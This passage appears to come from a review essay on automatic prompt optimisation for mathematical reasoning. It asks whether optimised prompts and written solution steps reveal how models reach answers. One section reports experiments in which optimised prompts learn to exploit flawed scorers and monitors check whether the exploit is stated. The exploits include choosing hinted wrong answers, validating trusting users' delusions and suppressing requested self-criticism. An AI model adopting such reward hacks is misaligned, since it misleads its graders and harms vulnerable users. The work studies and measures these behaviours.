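The net gain is 14 problems, or 5.6 percentage points. The six differences of form included an answer of E where the key had (E), and a pair of coordinates where the key had a column vector. A scorer that recognised these equivalences would have given the seed prompt 87.6% instead of 85.2%, which would cut the gain to 3.2 points. The audit did not cover the 19 problems marked wrong both times, so equivalent answers among those could change the gain again.

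The 12 unreadable answers are harder to interpret. In each case the model used all 4,096 tokens it was allowed and the visible reply was empty, which suggests that the limit cut it off during its hidden reasoning. Telling the model to omit the explanation shortens only the visible reply, so either something else in the new prompt made the hidden reasoning end sooner, or it happened to end sooner on the second attempt. The researchers could not inspect the reasoning behind the empty replies, so they could not tell whether the second attempt had corrected a mathematical error on any of these 12 problems.

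The results for Qwen3.8-27B look more like an improvement in mathematics. Exact match rose from 0.828 to 0.904, as the model gained 22 correct answers and lost 3. One request timed out under each prompt. The published breakdown by difficulty implies that 18 of the net gain of 19 were on difficult problems. On the 52 intermediate algebra problems, accuracy rose from 0.635 to 0.923. Giummarra and colleagues treat these subgroup results as exploratory.

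Better reasoning would produce this pattern, but so would an output limit, because hard problems tend to need the most working. Qwen had the same 4,096-token limit as DeepSeek. A reply that reaches the limit still counts as a successful request, as DeepSeek's 12 empty replies did. The limit could therefore have cut short different numbers of replies even though the number of timeouts was equal.

Qwen's optimised prompt is also largely about getting the model to finish its answer. It includes a warning that several earlier attempts ran too long and produced no answer, along with instructions to choose one method, keep the reasoning short and avoid second-guessing. The only verification it calls for is "a brief sanity check", and only if that is fast. But the prompt also includes mathematics that could help directly, such as a formula for the centre of a circle and a matrix for reflections.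 Without a problem-by-problem audit like DeepSeek's, the published records are not enough to show which of these raised the score.

In an earlier run of the full Qwen experiment, GEPA chose a different prompt, and exact match rose from 0.804 to 0.852. This gives some idea of how much the result depends on a particular search. The comparison between the two scores is less reliable because of server trouble, which caused 40 requests to fail under the seed prompt and 26 under the optimised one.

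Agrawal and colleagues report a ten-point gain for GPT-4.1 mini on AIME 2025. AIME answers are whole numbers, so the gain cannot have come from changes in how the model writes degree signs or lettered options. It could still have come from the model finishing its answers more often, and the accuracy figures do not distinguish this from better mathematics.

*Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that prompts can help with hard problems. When an optimiser learns from records of past runs, a prompt tried mostly on easy problems will look better than it is. The paper's method, Causal Prompt Optimization, tries to separate the effect of the prompt from the difficulty of the problem. It represents prompts and problems as lists of numbers that capture their meaning. It then estimates the score predicted from the problem alone, subtracts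 it, and looks at how the remainder varies with the prompt. It uses the resulting estimate to search for a prompt suited to each problem, without running the model on every candidate.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on MATH and on two benchmarks for charts and data analysis. It was the most accurate method overall on all three, mainly because it did better on hard problems. When they replaced the causal estimate with an ordinary prediction of the score, changing nothing else, performance fell substantially, especially on the hard problems, so the advantage is unlikely to have come from the search procedure alone. These results are good evidence that the choice of prompt matters for difficult mathematics, but weaker evidence about transparency, because higher accuracy does not show whether the model's written working changed or whether the answer depended on it.

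### Prompt length and output length

Optimisation often lengthens prompts, but longer prompts don't reliably lead to longer replies. In the Qwen3.8-27B experiment, which has the clearest figures, input rose from about 163 tokens per problem to 1,414, including the problem itself. Subtracting input from the published totals leaves about 1,219 tokens of output before optimisation and 839 after. The model wrote roughly 31% less, but each successful reply used 63% more tokens in total because the instructions were so much longer.

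| Experiment | Working the new prompt requests | Prompt length | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathTales, Artemis | Every calculation, with checks | Longer | No figures |
| CrewAI, Artemis | As little as possible | Longer for the solver | Probably shorter; the published count includes input |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, GEPA | None | Longer | 34% shorter |
| Qwen3.8-27B, GEPA | A short derivation | Much longer | About 31% shorter |
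| Llama-2-7b-chat, GPO | Careful planning, with no set format | 5 words to 34 | No figures |

Pandey and colleagues found that the final prompt in their runs of a GEPA variant was often about twice as long in characters as the first, and they infer that models need detailed prompts to reason at their best. But on the algebra problems, the longer prompt required DeepSeek-V3.2 to return only a block of Lean code. They did not report how long the replies were.

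The algebra scores are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests a test set of 36 theorems. If so, the model proved 33 with the first GEPA prompt, 35 with a detailed hand-written prompt and all 36 with the final GEPA prompt. The last two differ by only one theorem. The final prompt also transferred unevenly to other models. GPT-5.4-mini scored 50.00% with the first GEPA prompt and 61.11% with the final one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 50.00% with both and slightly higher with the hand-written prompt. If models generally needed the extra detail to reason well, the final prompt should have helped more consistently. Pandey and colleagues conclude that the gains often depend on behaviour specific to one model.

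Optimisation does not always lengthen prompts. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the shorter optimised prompts led to fewer units of reasoning overall, although calculation and logical reasoning increased on math problems.

Zhang and colleagues compared 1,000 random prompts with 250 optimised ones, using three models of roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters and questions in five languages. They divided 1.68 million responses into about 10.3 million units. On MATH-500, accuracy averaged across the languages rose from 0.585 to 0.686 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.670 to 0.797 for Gemma 3 12B, and from 0.249 to 0.285 for Llama 3.1 8B.

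Unlike the comparisons of prompts and scores, this study classified what the models wrote under both sets of prompts. Its baseline is unusual, though, because the random prompts mixed up to 30 instructions and so contained more distractions to remove than a plain one-line seed prompt would have. The labels are also rough, since a second, larger model reclassified a sample of 15,000 responses and the two models agreed on only 58.1% of the labels.

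With those limits in mind, the study's findings on which kinds of reasoning accompany better results are relevant to the "Check" lines in the MathTales prompt. Across the three benchmarks, prompts that led models to calculate more and set more subgoals tended to have higher accuracy, while prompts that led them to verify more tended to do worse on several of the study's measures. Verification may not have caused the poorer results, since models might check their work more when they are struggling. But the correlation doesn't support the idea that an optimiser can improve answers simply by asking for more checks.

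## Whether the optimised prompt is itself a readable record

Someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer can read both the instruction the optimiser found and the reasoning the model then wrote. Biddulph and Carroll's version of the transparency view is about the instruction.

### Why rewriting tends to put a strategy into words

A prompt optimiser leaves the weights alone, so any change in the model's behaviour, apart from random variation between runs, must come from the difference between the original and optimised prompts, both of which are short texts. Reinforcement learning instead keeps the prompt fixed and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If flattery scores well, the model will flatter more, whether or not it writes down a plan to do so.

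So the cause of the new behaviour is in the prompt, but the prompt need not describe that behaviour. Some optimisers search for effective strings of tokens without regard to meaning. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that machine-generated prompts consist mainly of punctuation and nouns, many of them rare, and can steer a model even though they look like nonsense. GEPA's prompts are readable because a language model writes them as advice for another model, not because the score rewards readability.

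*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) includes a simple case in which the optimised prompt is a readable record. The researchers told a model to continue lists of numbers using only the digits 6 and 7. They then gave several optimisers the lists without the instruction, and the optimisers searched for a prompt that would make such lists likely. OPRO's best prompt asked for three-digit numbers "built only from 6s and 7s". Anyone who saw the lists could have guessed the rule, so this is a fairly easy test.

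### Experiments with flawed scorers

Biddulph and Carroll built three settings in which the scorer had a known flaw, so they would know which strategy to look for. Exploiting such a flaw instead of doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

In Hinted MMLU, the model answers multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a black square beside it. In Targeted Sycophancy, a simulated user asks about a delusional idea, and notes on past conversations show whether that user trusts AI uncritically. In Word Chain, the model links two words through common phrases and then must list reasons each link might be invalid. The grader reads this self-criticism, so an honest answer can lose marks. The table describes one of the highest-scoring prompts from each setting. The exploitation rate is how often the model used the exploit when it had the chance.

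| Setting | What the flawed scorer rewards | What the prompt asks for | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | The hinted answer if there is a hint, otherwise the correct one | Choose any option marked with a black square, whatever the facts | 100% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Agreement with trusting users, sensible pushback for sceptical ones | Validate users who act on AI advice unchecked, and debunk the beliefs of the others | 92% |
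| Word Chain | Short chains whose links the grader accepts | Call every link "Valid" and never express doubt | 92% |

Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA to optimise the prompt of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model doing the tasks, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude 4.5 Opus writing the revisions. For comparison, they trained the same model by reinforcement learning on the same flawed scores. For each response that used the exploit, GPT-5 judged whether the strategy appeared in the optimised prompt or, for the trained models, in the chain of thought. The monitor's recall is the share of these responses for which GPT-5 found the strategy.

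Among models that exploited the scorer often, recall was higher for GEPA's prompts than for the chains of thought in all three settings. The gap was widest in Word Chain, where recall was 0.93 for prompts from most versions of GEPA and 0.01 for the chains of thought. In Targeted Sycophancy, recall for the chains of thought reached 0.45 among the models with the highest exploitation rates. The gap was smaller in Hinted MMLU, partly because Qwen tends to mention the hint even when it doesn't follow it.

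In three of the four versions of GEPA, however, the researchers told the model writing the prompts to look for reward hacks. Without that request, GEPA described the exploit just as reliably in Hinted MMLU, but in each of the other settings only one run reached an exploitation rate above 60%. In Word Chain, that run's prompts had a recall of 0.32. The evidence that an ordinary optimiser discloses its strategy without being asked therefore comes mostly from Hinted MMLU, where the exploit was easy to find. Biddulph and Carroll reply that being able to ask is an advantage, since reinforcement learning has no direct equivalent.

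The prompts were also less ambiguous than the chains of thought. When Claude Opus 5 repeated GPT-5's judgements on 500 prompts and 500 chains of thought, the two models disagreed on 4.2% of the prompts and 18.0% of the chains. In one chain, the model noted that the user believed the answer was A, set out to understand why, and then answered A. It is unclear from the text whether the model was deferring to the user. If Opus 5 was right in every disagreement, the figure for Targeted Sycophancy would rise from 0.45 to about 0.75, which is still below the figure for GEPA's prompts.

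A prompt can describe a strategy that the model doesn't carry out. Depending on the setting, 78% to 87% of the prompts that GPT-5 flagged led the model to exploit the scorer on at least 40% of its opportunities. In many of the failures, the hint was an answer that the model appeared to have given earlier. The optimised prompt required the model to repeat that answer, but the user asked it not to anchor on it, and Qwen often followed the user's request. When the researchers deleted that request, the average score under one such prompt rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

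### Removing the offending instructions

If a prompt states the strategy in words, an editor can delete the strategy. Biddulph and Carroll call this sanitising. They gave Gemini 3 Pro each optimised prompt with a description of the exploit, and asked it to remove whatever encouraged the exploit and keep the rest. In one Targeted Sycophancy prompt, the edit removed the test of how trusting the user was and left advice to reject every delusion kindly. Across the three settings, sanitising reduced exploitation, lowered the flawed score and raised the true reward, a second score that measures what the researchers wanted.

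The Word Chain averages are the most detailed:

| Prompt | True reward | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised by GEPA | 0.392 | 0.470 |
| Sanitised with a description of the exploit | 0.492 | 0.247 |
| Sanitised with only a general definition of reward hacking | 0.412 | 0.434 |

The true reward here is the average of two parts: the quality of the chain, judged without the commentary, and whether the reply contains genuine self-criticism. The exploitation rate $h$ is the share of replies without such self-criticism, so if $q$ is the average quality of the chains,

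$$\text{true reward} = \frac{q + (1-h)}{2}$$

This gives $q \approx 0.25$ before sanitising and $q \approx 0.23$ afterwards. The chains were about as good as before, and the whole improvement came from the return of self-criticism. An editor would hope for this, although about half of the exploitation remained.

The general definition worked about as well as the specific one in the other two settings but did little in Word Chain. Gemini left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it had not seen that every user asked for a critique. A reader who doesn't know the task could likewise miss an exploit that the prompt states plainly.

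Leftover phrases sometimes still encouraged the behaviour. In Hinted MMLU, some questions contained a fake grading script that gave away the hinted answer. A prompt describing the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy that answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, a request for jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" led the model to support delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human editor would probably notice such phrases. That seems plausible for these examples, but the editor in their experiments was a language model.

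### What a prompt can leave out

In two of the three settings, no prompt scored as well as reinforcement learning, so the prompts may be missing some of what the model learned in training. By contrast, Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, by 6 percentage points on average across six tasks. The two studies used different tasks, and Biddulph and Carroll continued training until the reward levelled off, which took 20 to 160 times as many attempts as GEPA used.

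Giving GEPA the answers of a model already trained by reinforcement learning narrowed the gap in Word Chain, raising the final score by 0.177. The paper suggests using this method to describe in words what a trained model has learned. But a prompt could reproduce the model's answers using a different rule, so the description would need to be checked on cases where the two rules give different answers.

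An optimised prompt also need not mention what the model already does. In an earlier version of Word Chain, the user's request for criticism was weaker and Qwen rarely criticised itself under any prompt, so the optimised prompts did not need to forbid it. None of the three settings involved worked solutions to math problems, but the same is probably true there. A reasoning model that already breaks problems into parts will do so under a prompt that never mentions it, so a reader cannot infer the model's method from what the prompt leaves out.

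### Instructions that work for no stated reason

OPRO's best-known instructions are readable but explain very little. In Yang and colleagues' search on GSM8K, "Let's solve the problem" scored 60.5% on the training sample. "Let's break it down!" reached 71.3% at step 4, and "Let's do the math!" reached 78.2% at step 6. The eventual winner, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", appeared at step 107 with 80.2%.

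The training sample was 3.5% of 7,473 problems, or about 261, so the scores of the last two instructions differed by about five problems. On the test set of 1,319 problems, "Break this down" scored 79.9% and the winning instruction 80.2%, a difference of about four problems, so there is little improvement to attribute to the winner's mention of a deep breath.

Small changes in wording could make a large difference to accuracy. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% on the test set and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, scored only 49.4%. The meaning of the instructions doesn't obviously explain why combining them lowered the score so much.

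The way Yang and colleagues used these phrases may partly explain this. The model, PaLM 2-L, had not been trained to follow instructions, so they placed each phrase at the start of its answer and let it continue. "Take a deep breath" was therefore the opening line of the answer, and it may have helped by making a worked solution a likely continuation. Someone who read it as a command that the model obeyed would misunderstand what happened.

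In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) had three open models optimise their own prompts on small samples of GSM8K, and compared the results with 60 hand-written combinations of phrases such as "This will be fun!" For a sample of 50 questions, Llama2-70B produced a prompt in the style of *Star Trek*, with the instruction to "plot a course through this turbulence", and the answer began with a captain's log entry. They concluded that an affinity for *Star Trek* appeared to improve the model's mathematical reasoning.

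Battle and Gollapudi's own scores give little support for this. With the optimised prompt, the model solved 33 of the 50 questions used to choose the prompt but only 26 of 50 separate evaluation questions. With no system message, it solved 30 of the evaluation questions. They ranked prompts by their average over both sets, so the score used to select the prompt also counted in its favour. They also tried samples of 10, 25 and 100 questions, and Llama2-70B's optimised prompt did not beat an empty system message on the evaluation questions at any of the four sizes.

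Later work has not shown that particular phrases help reliably. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) found that OPRO was not effective with small models. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that most of the fixed emotional openings it tested on several kinds of task changed accuracy only slightly. Neither study repeats the original experiments exactly, but both suggest that the best phrase from one search is a poor guide to what will help another model.

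A deliberate search for irrelevant prompts had more success. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a model write prompts about style, ritual or persona and discarded any that contained forbidden words. For math, these included "calculate", "number" and "proof". They kept the best-scoring prompts and varied them over three rounds. With Qwen3.5-27B, the resulting prompts averaged 92.0% on GSM8K and 46.0% on MATH-500. PromptWizard, an optimiser that is free to write about the task, reached 83.1% and 33.3%. The irrelevant prompts also averaged higher on both benchmarks with the three other models tested.

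The low MATH-500 scores make it hard to tell what improved. Qwen3.8-27B, a later model of the same size, scored 82.8% with the plain seed prompt in Giummarra and colleagues' experiment. Many of the failures in the Batorski study may therefore have been unreadable or unfinished answers, and an odd persona could make such answers less common without improving the mathematics.

Batorski and colleagues also found irrelevant prompts that made models answer GSM8K problems with even numbers, prime numbers or numbers below 10. These prompts usually worked better than a direct instruction. This is a more serious problem for Biddulph and Carroll's argument, because the optimiser learned a strategy that did not appear in the prompt, even though every word of the prompt was readable. Their defence would be that the search banned relevant words, whereas GEPA encourages its writer to include them. The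 experiment therefore shows that such prompts exist, but not how often an ordinary optimiser would find one.

### When a sensible prompt misleads

A prompt can also look like a sensible description of the task and still mislead readers about the replies. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) tested three optimisers on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts. The prompts told the model to output a JSON object, a standard data format, and nothing else. Under GEPA's prompts, 38.9% of replies contained reasoning before the object, which a person who read only that instruction would not have expected. The share of exactly correct answers under these prompts rose from 19.3% to 62.2%.

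The advice in an optimised prompt also may not come from specific lessons in the example problems. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* by giving optimisers false reference answers. On an arithmetic task with invented operators, they added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to each correct answer. When the false answers affected only the feedback used to write new prompts, the researchers found no significant loss of accuracy on that task or on two others. They think optimisers mostly learn the general format of a task and broad advice, such as to reason before answering. Their tests could have missed modest losses, but the result is evidence against the idea that the prompts recorded specific lessons from the answers.

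The finished prompt doesn't show why the optimiser added each instruction, either. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues describe GEPA's search path as uninterpretable. When GEPA started from a defective seed prompt on GSM8K, it lowered accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%. Their alternative, VISTA, separates guessing what went wrong from rewriting the prompt and labels each guess, so a reader at least has a stated reason to examine.

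### From the prompt to a particular solution

A model can solve one problem and fail the next under the same prompt, so the prompt alone cannot explain the difference. The prompt can show the instructions the optimiser produced and sometimes what the scorer rewards, as with the notation rules in the MATH-500 prompt. A reader also has good reason to distrust the model's explanation if the prompt tells it to choose whichever option has a black square and it chooses that option.

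Knowing the prompt changes how a reader should interpret the steps in a model's solution to a math problem. When a model writes "Check: 24 + 16 = 40" without being asked, a reader might infer that the model was unsure of the sum. Under the MathTales prompt, which requires a check after every operation, the same line shows only that the model followed the format.

Reading an instruction in the optimised prompt does not show whether it contributed to the score. Gong and Wen found that adding phrases such as "make sure to" or "do not" was associated with accuracy about 10 points lower on math, although much of the difference came from one set of word problems, MultiArith.

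Biddulph and Carroll test which instructions matter by dividing a prompt into small pieces, removing different combinations and keeping the versions with the best balance of length and score. One Word Chain prompt shrank from 1,787 characters to 663, while its score went from 0.63 to 0.65. In all three settings, they could cut prompts to less than half their length, keep at least 95% of the score and still find the exploit described as often as before.

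The same method could show whether the MathTales agent solves fewer problems without its instruction to check. That would measure the instruction's average effect over many problems. To find out whether a particular check affected a particular answer, a researcher would have to change the check itself.

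## Whether the written steps and checks produce the answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends only on the text before it, so an explanation written after an answer cannot have produced that answer. To test whether steps written before the answer produced it, researchers delete or alter those steps and check whether the answer changes.

### Explanations that follow the answer

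*CANTANTE* (Zehle, 2026) optimised the prompts of a team of four agents that solves GSM8K problems. Three agents work on each problem separately, and a fourth compares their numbers and explanations and gives the final answer. All four run on a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The optimiser uses another language model to compare several runs on the same problem, rate how much each agent helped, and revise each agent's prompt accordingly. Average accuracy over three searches rose from 59.2% to 82.3%, while total tokens per problem, including input, fell slightly.

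The best set of prompts scored 85.6%. The prompt for one of its solvers requires "a complete, manual, step-by-step calculation" with all reasoning made explicit. But it also requires the reply to consist of exactly two fields, the number and then the justification. A model that follows this format writes its number before any of the justification.

The model may still have reasoned before filling in the fields. Zehle notes that agents can do this, and that the system passes on only what the fields contain. A reply could therefore include working that is not passed on, although the 512-token limit leaves little room for it. In that case the justification is a second account of the reasoning and may not match the first. Otherwise, the model found the number without written steps and wrote the justification afterwards. Zehle does not report how often each of these happened.

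Even if one agent writes the justification after producing its number, the text can still influence the team's final answer, because the fourth agent reads it and has instructions to verify the reasoning.

This order probably did not come from the optimiser. The starting prompts that Zehle prints already put the number first, though they come from another of the three searches, and the scorer checks only the team's final number. Swapping the two fields and rerunning the test would show whether the order affects accuracy.

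### Deleting one step at a time

The tests described from here on used ordinary prompts, so applying their results to optimised prompts is an inference.

Basu and Chakraborty asked models to solve GSM8K problems step by step and split each reply into sentences, leaving out very short ones. For each sentence, they showed the model the problem again, once with all the other sentences (to measure step necessity) and once with that sentence alone (to measure step sufficiency). Let $y$ be the original answer, $y_{-i}$ the answer without step $i$, and $y_i$ the answer with only step $i$. For a solution with $n$ steps,

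$$\text{Nec}=\frac{\#\{i: y_{-i}\neq y\}}{n},\qquad \text{Suf}=\frac{\#\{i: y_i=y\}}{n}$$

The score $\text{Nec}\times(1-\text{Suf})$ combines the necessity and sufficiency of the steps. It is close to 1 when nearly every step is needed and hardly any step is enough by itself to give the answer. It is 0 when no deletion changes the answer, or when every step alone gives the answer.

The pencil problem shows that the score can miss differences in how models reach an answer. Suppose three models all write "24 + 16 = 40. 40 ÷ 8 = 5." and differ only in how many operations they can carry out without writing anything down. A model that can't carry out any copies the last number it sees.

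| Unwritten operations the model can do | Answer with no steps | Answer with only 24 + 16 = 40 | Answer with only 40 ÷ 8 = 5 | Nec | Suf | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong | 40 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One | Wrong | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With two steps, deleting one is the same as showing the other alone, so the same two results give both measures.

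The model that copies numbers clearly depends on its written work, yet the addition counts as unnecessary under this test. The model could not have written the division without the addition, but once the division is written, deleting the addition does not change the answer. The test therefore measures a step's direct effect on the answer and misses any effect through later steps.

The other two models both score 0, although one fails without written steps and the other does not need them. Telling them apart requires a comparison with each model's accuracy when it writes nothing.

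The GSM8K results vary enormously between models:

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 91.3% | 5.7% | 0.861 |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 |
| Six small models, average | 55% | 14% | 0.473 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7% | 35.8% | 0.345 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 28.4% | 70.5% | 0.084 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.017 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.6% | 93.4% | 0.002 |
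| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 |

Models that wrote more steps did not depend on them more. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote an average of 7.0 steps per problem and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 2.8, but necessity was below 5% for both. On made-up problems with three or four chained operations, necessity was 18% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 7% for Claude Opus, compared with 98% for MiniMax-M2.5.

The o4-mini figures are hard to accept as reported. The test prompts include the original question, so a model that can solve GSM8K problems should usually get the right answer whichever sentence comes with the question. Yet when o4-mini saw a single step, it gave its original answer only 1.7% of the time. Its results on classifying reviews as positive or negative are even stranger. Guessing would match the original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched it 1.6% of the time, and shuffling its sentences changed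 91% of its answers.

One possible explanation is that many of the test replies were empty or unreadable, since such replies would count as changed answers. The limit on o4-mini's output covers its hidden reasoning, so a low limit can cut the model off before it writes anything visible, as happened to DeepSeek V4 Flash in Giummarra and colleagues' experiment. Basu and Chakraborty do not report this problem for o4-mini, but they found a comparable one in a news-classification task. When they corrected the program that extracts the answers, Claude Opus's necessity dropped from 73% to 3.5%.

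Failures of this kind raise necessity and lower sufficiency, so they cast doubt on the table's high scores but not its low ones. They also weaken the contrast between o4-mini and ordinary models, which is part of the argument that faithfulness depends on training.

High necessity can also be a sign of a weak model. The small models have 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, and a model that cannot redo a missing calculation will get a different answer when that calculation is removed. Basu and Chakraborty also measured attention, the weight a model gives to different parts of the text when it produces its answer. On GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B had a necessity of 55%, but its attention to the written reasoning was the same whether the sentences were in order or shuffled, which suggests that it was not following the argument.

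### Three modes of written reasoning

Basu and Chakraborty also asked the models for the answer alone on 100 examples per task, to see which models needed to write out their reasoning. They then sorted 22 combinations of model and task by how much written reasoning improved accuracy and how many steps were necessary.

| | Written reasoning adds more than 20 points | It adds 20 points or less |
|---|---|---|
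| Necessity above 20% | Genuine reasoning: 7 combinations | None |
| Necessity of 20% or less | Scaffolding: 6 combinations | Decoration: 9 combinations |

The imaginary model that can do only one operation without writing it down is an example of scaffolding. It has to write out one of the two steps, but either is enough.

Kimi-K2.5 is the most extreme real case. It solved 2% of the GSM8K problems when it gave only the answer and 96% when it wrote out its reasoning, yet only about 1% of its steps were necessary. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that Kimi cannot work without written steps. To rule out the format as the cause, they tried three ways of asking for a bare answer, and Kimi scored 0% with all of them.

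These zeros suggest instead that Kimi's replies were empty or unreadable, because it also scored 0% on the reviews, where guessing would get about half right. A model that answered but reasoned badly would not score zero there. The sufficiency result also makes it hard to believe that Kimi can't work without its steps. Given a single sentence from the solution, even an early one, Kimi reached its original answer 91% of the time, so it must have done much of the remaining work without the other sentences. Kimi may well be using its reasoning as scaffolding, but 94 points is probably too high an estimate of how much it helps.

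DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 55 points on GSM8K with a necessity of about 4%, which is a less extreme example of the same pattern.

### Altering the numbers in a step

Zhao and colleagues alter a step by adding a random offset of up to 3 in either direction to each number in it, which leaves the step's wording and length almost unchanged. They delete a step only if it contains no numbers. They then cut the reasoning off at that point, add the words "The final result is", and measure the model's confidence in the answer it gave after its full reasoning.

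They do this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps altered too. Write $c$ for the earlier steps and $s$ for the step under test, with $c'$ and $s'$ for the altered versions. If $P$ is the model's confidence in its original answer, the step's True-Thinking Score is

$$\text{TTS}(s)=\tfrac12\Big(\big|P(c,s)-P(c,s')\big|+\big|P(c',s)-P(c',s')\big|\Big)$$

The difference $P(c,s)-P(c,s')$ shows whether the step matters when the work around it is correct. The difference $P(c',s)-P(c',s')$ shows whether the step can lead the model to its original answer when the earlier work is wrong. Zhao and colleagues use absolute values because the model is still using a step when that step leads it towards a wrong answer.

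Take the last two steps of the long pencil solution, with invented confidences in the answer 5:

| Step | Earlier steps intact: original, altered | Earlier steps altered: original, altered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ÷ 8 = 5 | 0.98, 0.58 | 0.90, 0.10 | ½(0.40 + 0.80) = 0.60 |
| Check: 8 × 5 = 40 | 0.990, 0.988 | 0.104, 0.100 | ½(0.002 + 0.004) = 0.003 |

With the earlier steps altered, the division might read 41 ÷ 8 = 7. The check, 8 × 5 = 40, supports 5, and a model that used it would become more confident in 5. Here the confidence in 5 stays at about 0.10, so the check has almost no effect.

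Zhao and colleagues treat a score of 0.005 or less, an average change in confidence of at most half a percentage point, as a sign that a step is decorative. On problems from MATH, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored this low, as did over 30% of those from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, which a reader might expect the answer to depend on.

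A few steps had most of the influence. When a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions worked on AIME problems, 6.4% of its steps had influence scores above 0.3, and only 2.3% scored above 0.7. Influential steps were more common later in the reasoning but were mixed with decorative ones throughout, so a reader could not identify them by position alone.

Zhao and colleagues also deleted many steps at once. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when they removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. So the higher-scoring half was usually enough to give the answer. But the model may have needed the lower-scoring steps to find the higher-scoring ones, as the model in the pencil example needed its addition to write the division.

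Some decorative steps present themselves as checks. In one problem, Nemotron3-Nano had to simplify

$$\frac{\sec x}{\sin x}-\frac{\sin x}{\cos x}$$

One model put two fractions over a common denominator and correctly got $\cot x$. It then wrote "Check:" and repeated the calculation. Altering the numbers in the check changed the model's confidence in $\cot x$ by $6.4\times10^{-12}$ with the earlier steps intact and by $4.5\times10^{-14}$ with them altered. In another case, a model calculated the side of an octagon as about 4.142 inches, wrote that it would compute the value more accurately, and got 4.14 again. Every step of this recalculation scored below 0.005.

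### Checks that repeat and checks that test

The check on $\cot x$ follows the same route as the original derivation, so it would probably repeat any mistake in the method. Substituting a number for $x$ would be a more independent test. At $x = 45°$, the original expression equals 2 − 1 = 1, and $\cot x$ also equals 1.

The MathTales example, which checks 24 + 16 = 40 by writing the sum again, has the same weakness. Repeating the sum can catch an error if the model really does the addition again. Subtracting 16 from the total would also give the model a result to compare with a known number, the original 24 pencils. But a model that had miswritten the total as 42 could write "42 − 16 = 24" without doing the subtraction, so the form of a check does not guarantee that it tests anything.

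Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, worked out when checking improves accuracy in a simplified setting. A model proposes a step, checks it, and tries again whenever the check rejects it. Let $\mu$ be the chance that a proposed step is right, $e_-$ the chance that the check rejects a right step, and $e_+$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance that an accepted step is right is then

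$$\frac{\mu(1-e_-)}{\mu(1-e_-)+(1-\mu)e_+}$$

This is greater than $\mu$ exactly when $e_-+e_+<1$, so the check only has to be better than guessing. Suppose 80% of proposed steps are right, and the check rejects 10% of the right steps and accepts half of the wrong ones. Then 88% of accepted steps are right, and the chance of getting two steps in a row right rises from 64% to 77%. A check that only copies the previous line accepts everything, so $e_-=0$ and $e_+=1$, and accuracy does not change.

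The result assumes unlimited retries, which real models do not have. Yu and colleagues did find that checking helped very small networks, with 1 to 16 million parameters, multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. When they used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers, the networks checked more often but did not reliably make fewer checking errors. A prompt optimiser that also rewards correct final answers could favour prompts that produce more checks without improving them, although Yu and colleagues did not study prompts.

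Most checks by larger models find nothing wrong. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label the steps that four reasoning models wrote on competition problems and MATH-500. Steps in which a model commented on its own reasoning often made up a third or more of the total. They were most common on MATH-500, the easiest benchmark, so the models did not reserve them for hard problems. For Qwen3-8B, between 40% and 58% of these steps rechecked an earlier result, and about 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed it.

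The other 5% to 15% of checks found an error, which could matter a lot in a long solution. A check that confirms a correct step may still be useful, because wrong steps can't be identified in advance. Better evidence that some checks are wasted comes from preventing them. Long and colleagues built a system that compares each new check with similar past ones and prompts the model to move on if those rarely found an error. It reduced token use by up to 20.3% without lowering accuracy.

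Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, used a simpler method. They blocked the word "wait" whenever a model gave it a low probability, because in those cases it often introduces a check that only confirms a correct step. This shortened output by 8.4% to 18.7% across five models, with nearly the same accuracy.

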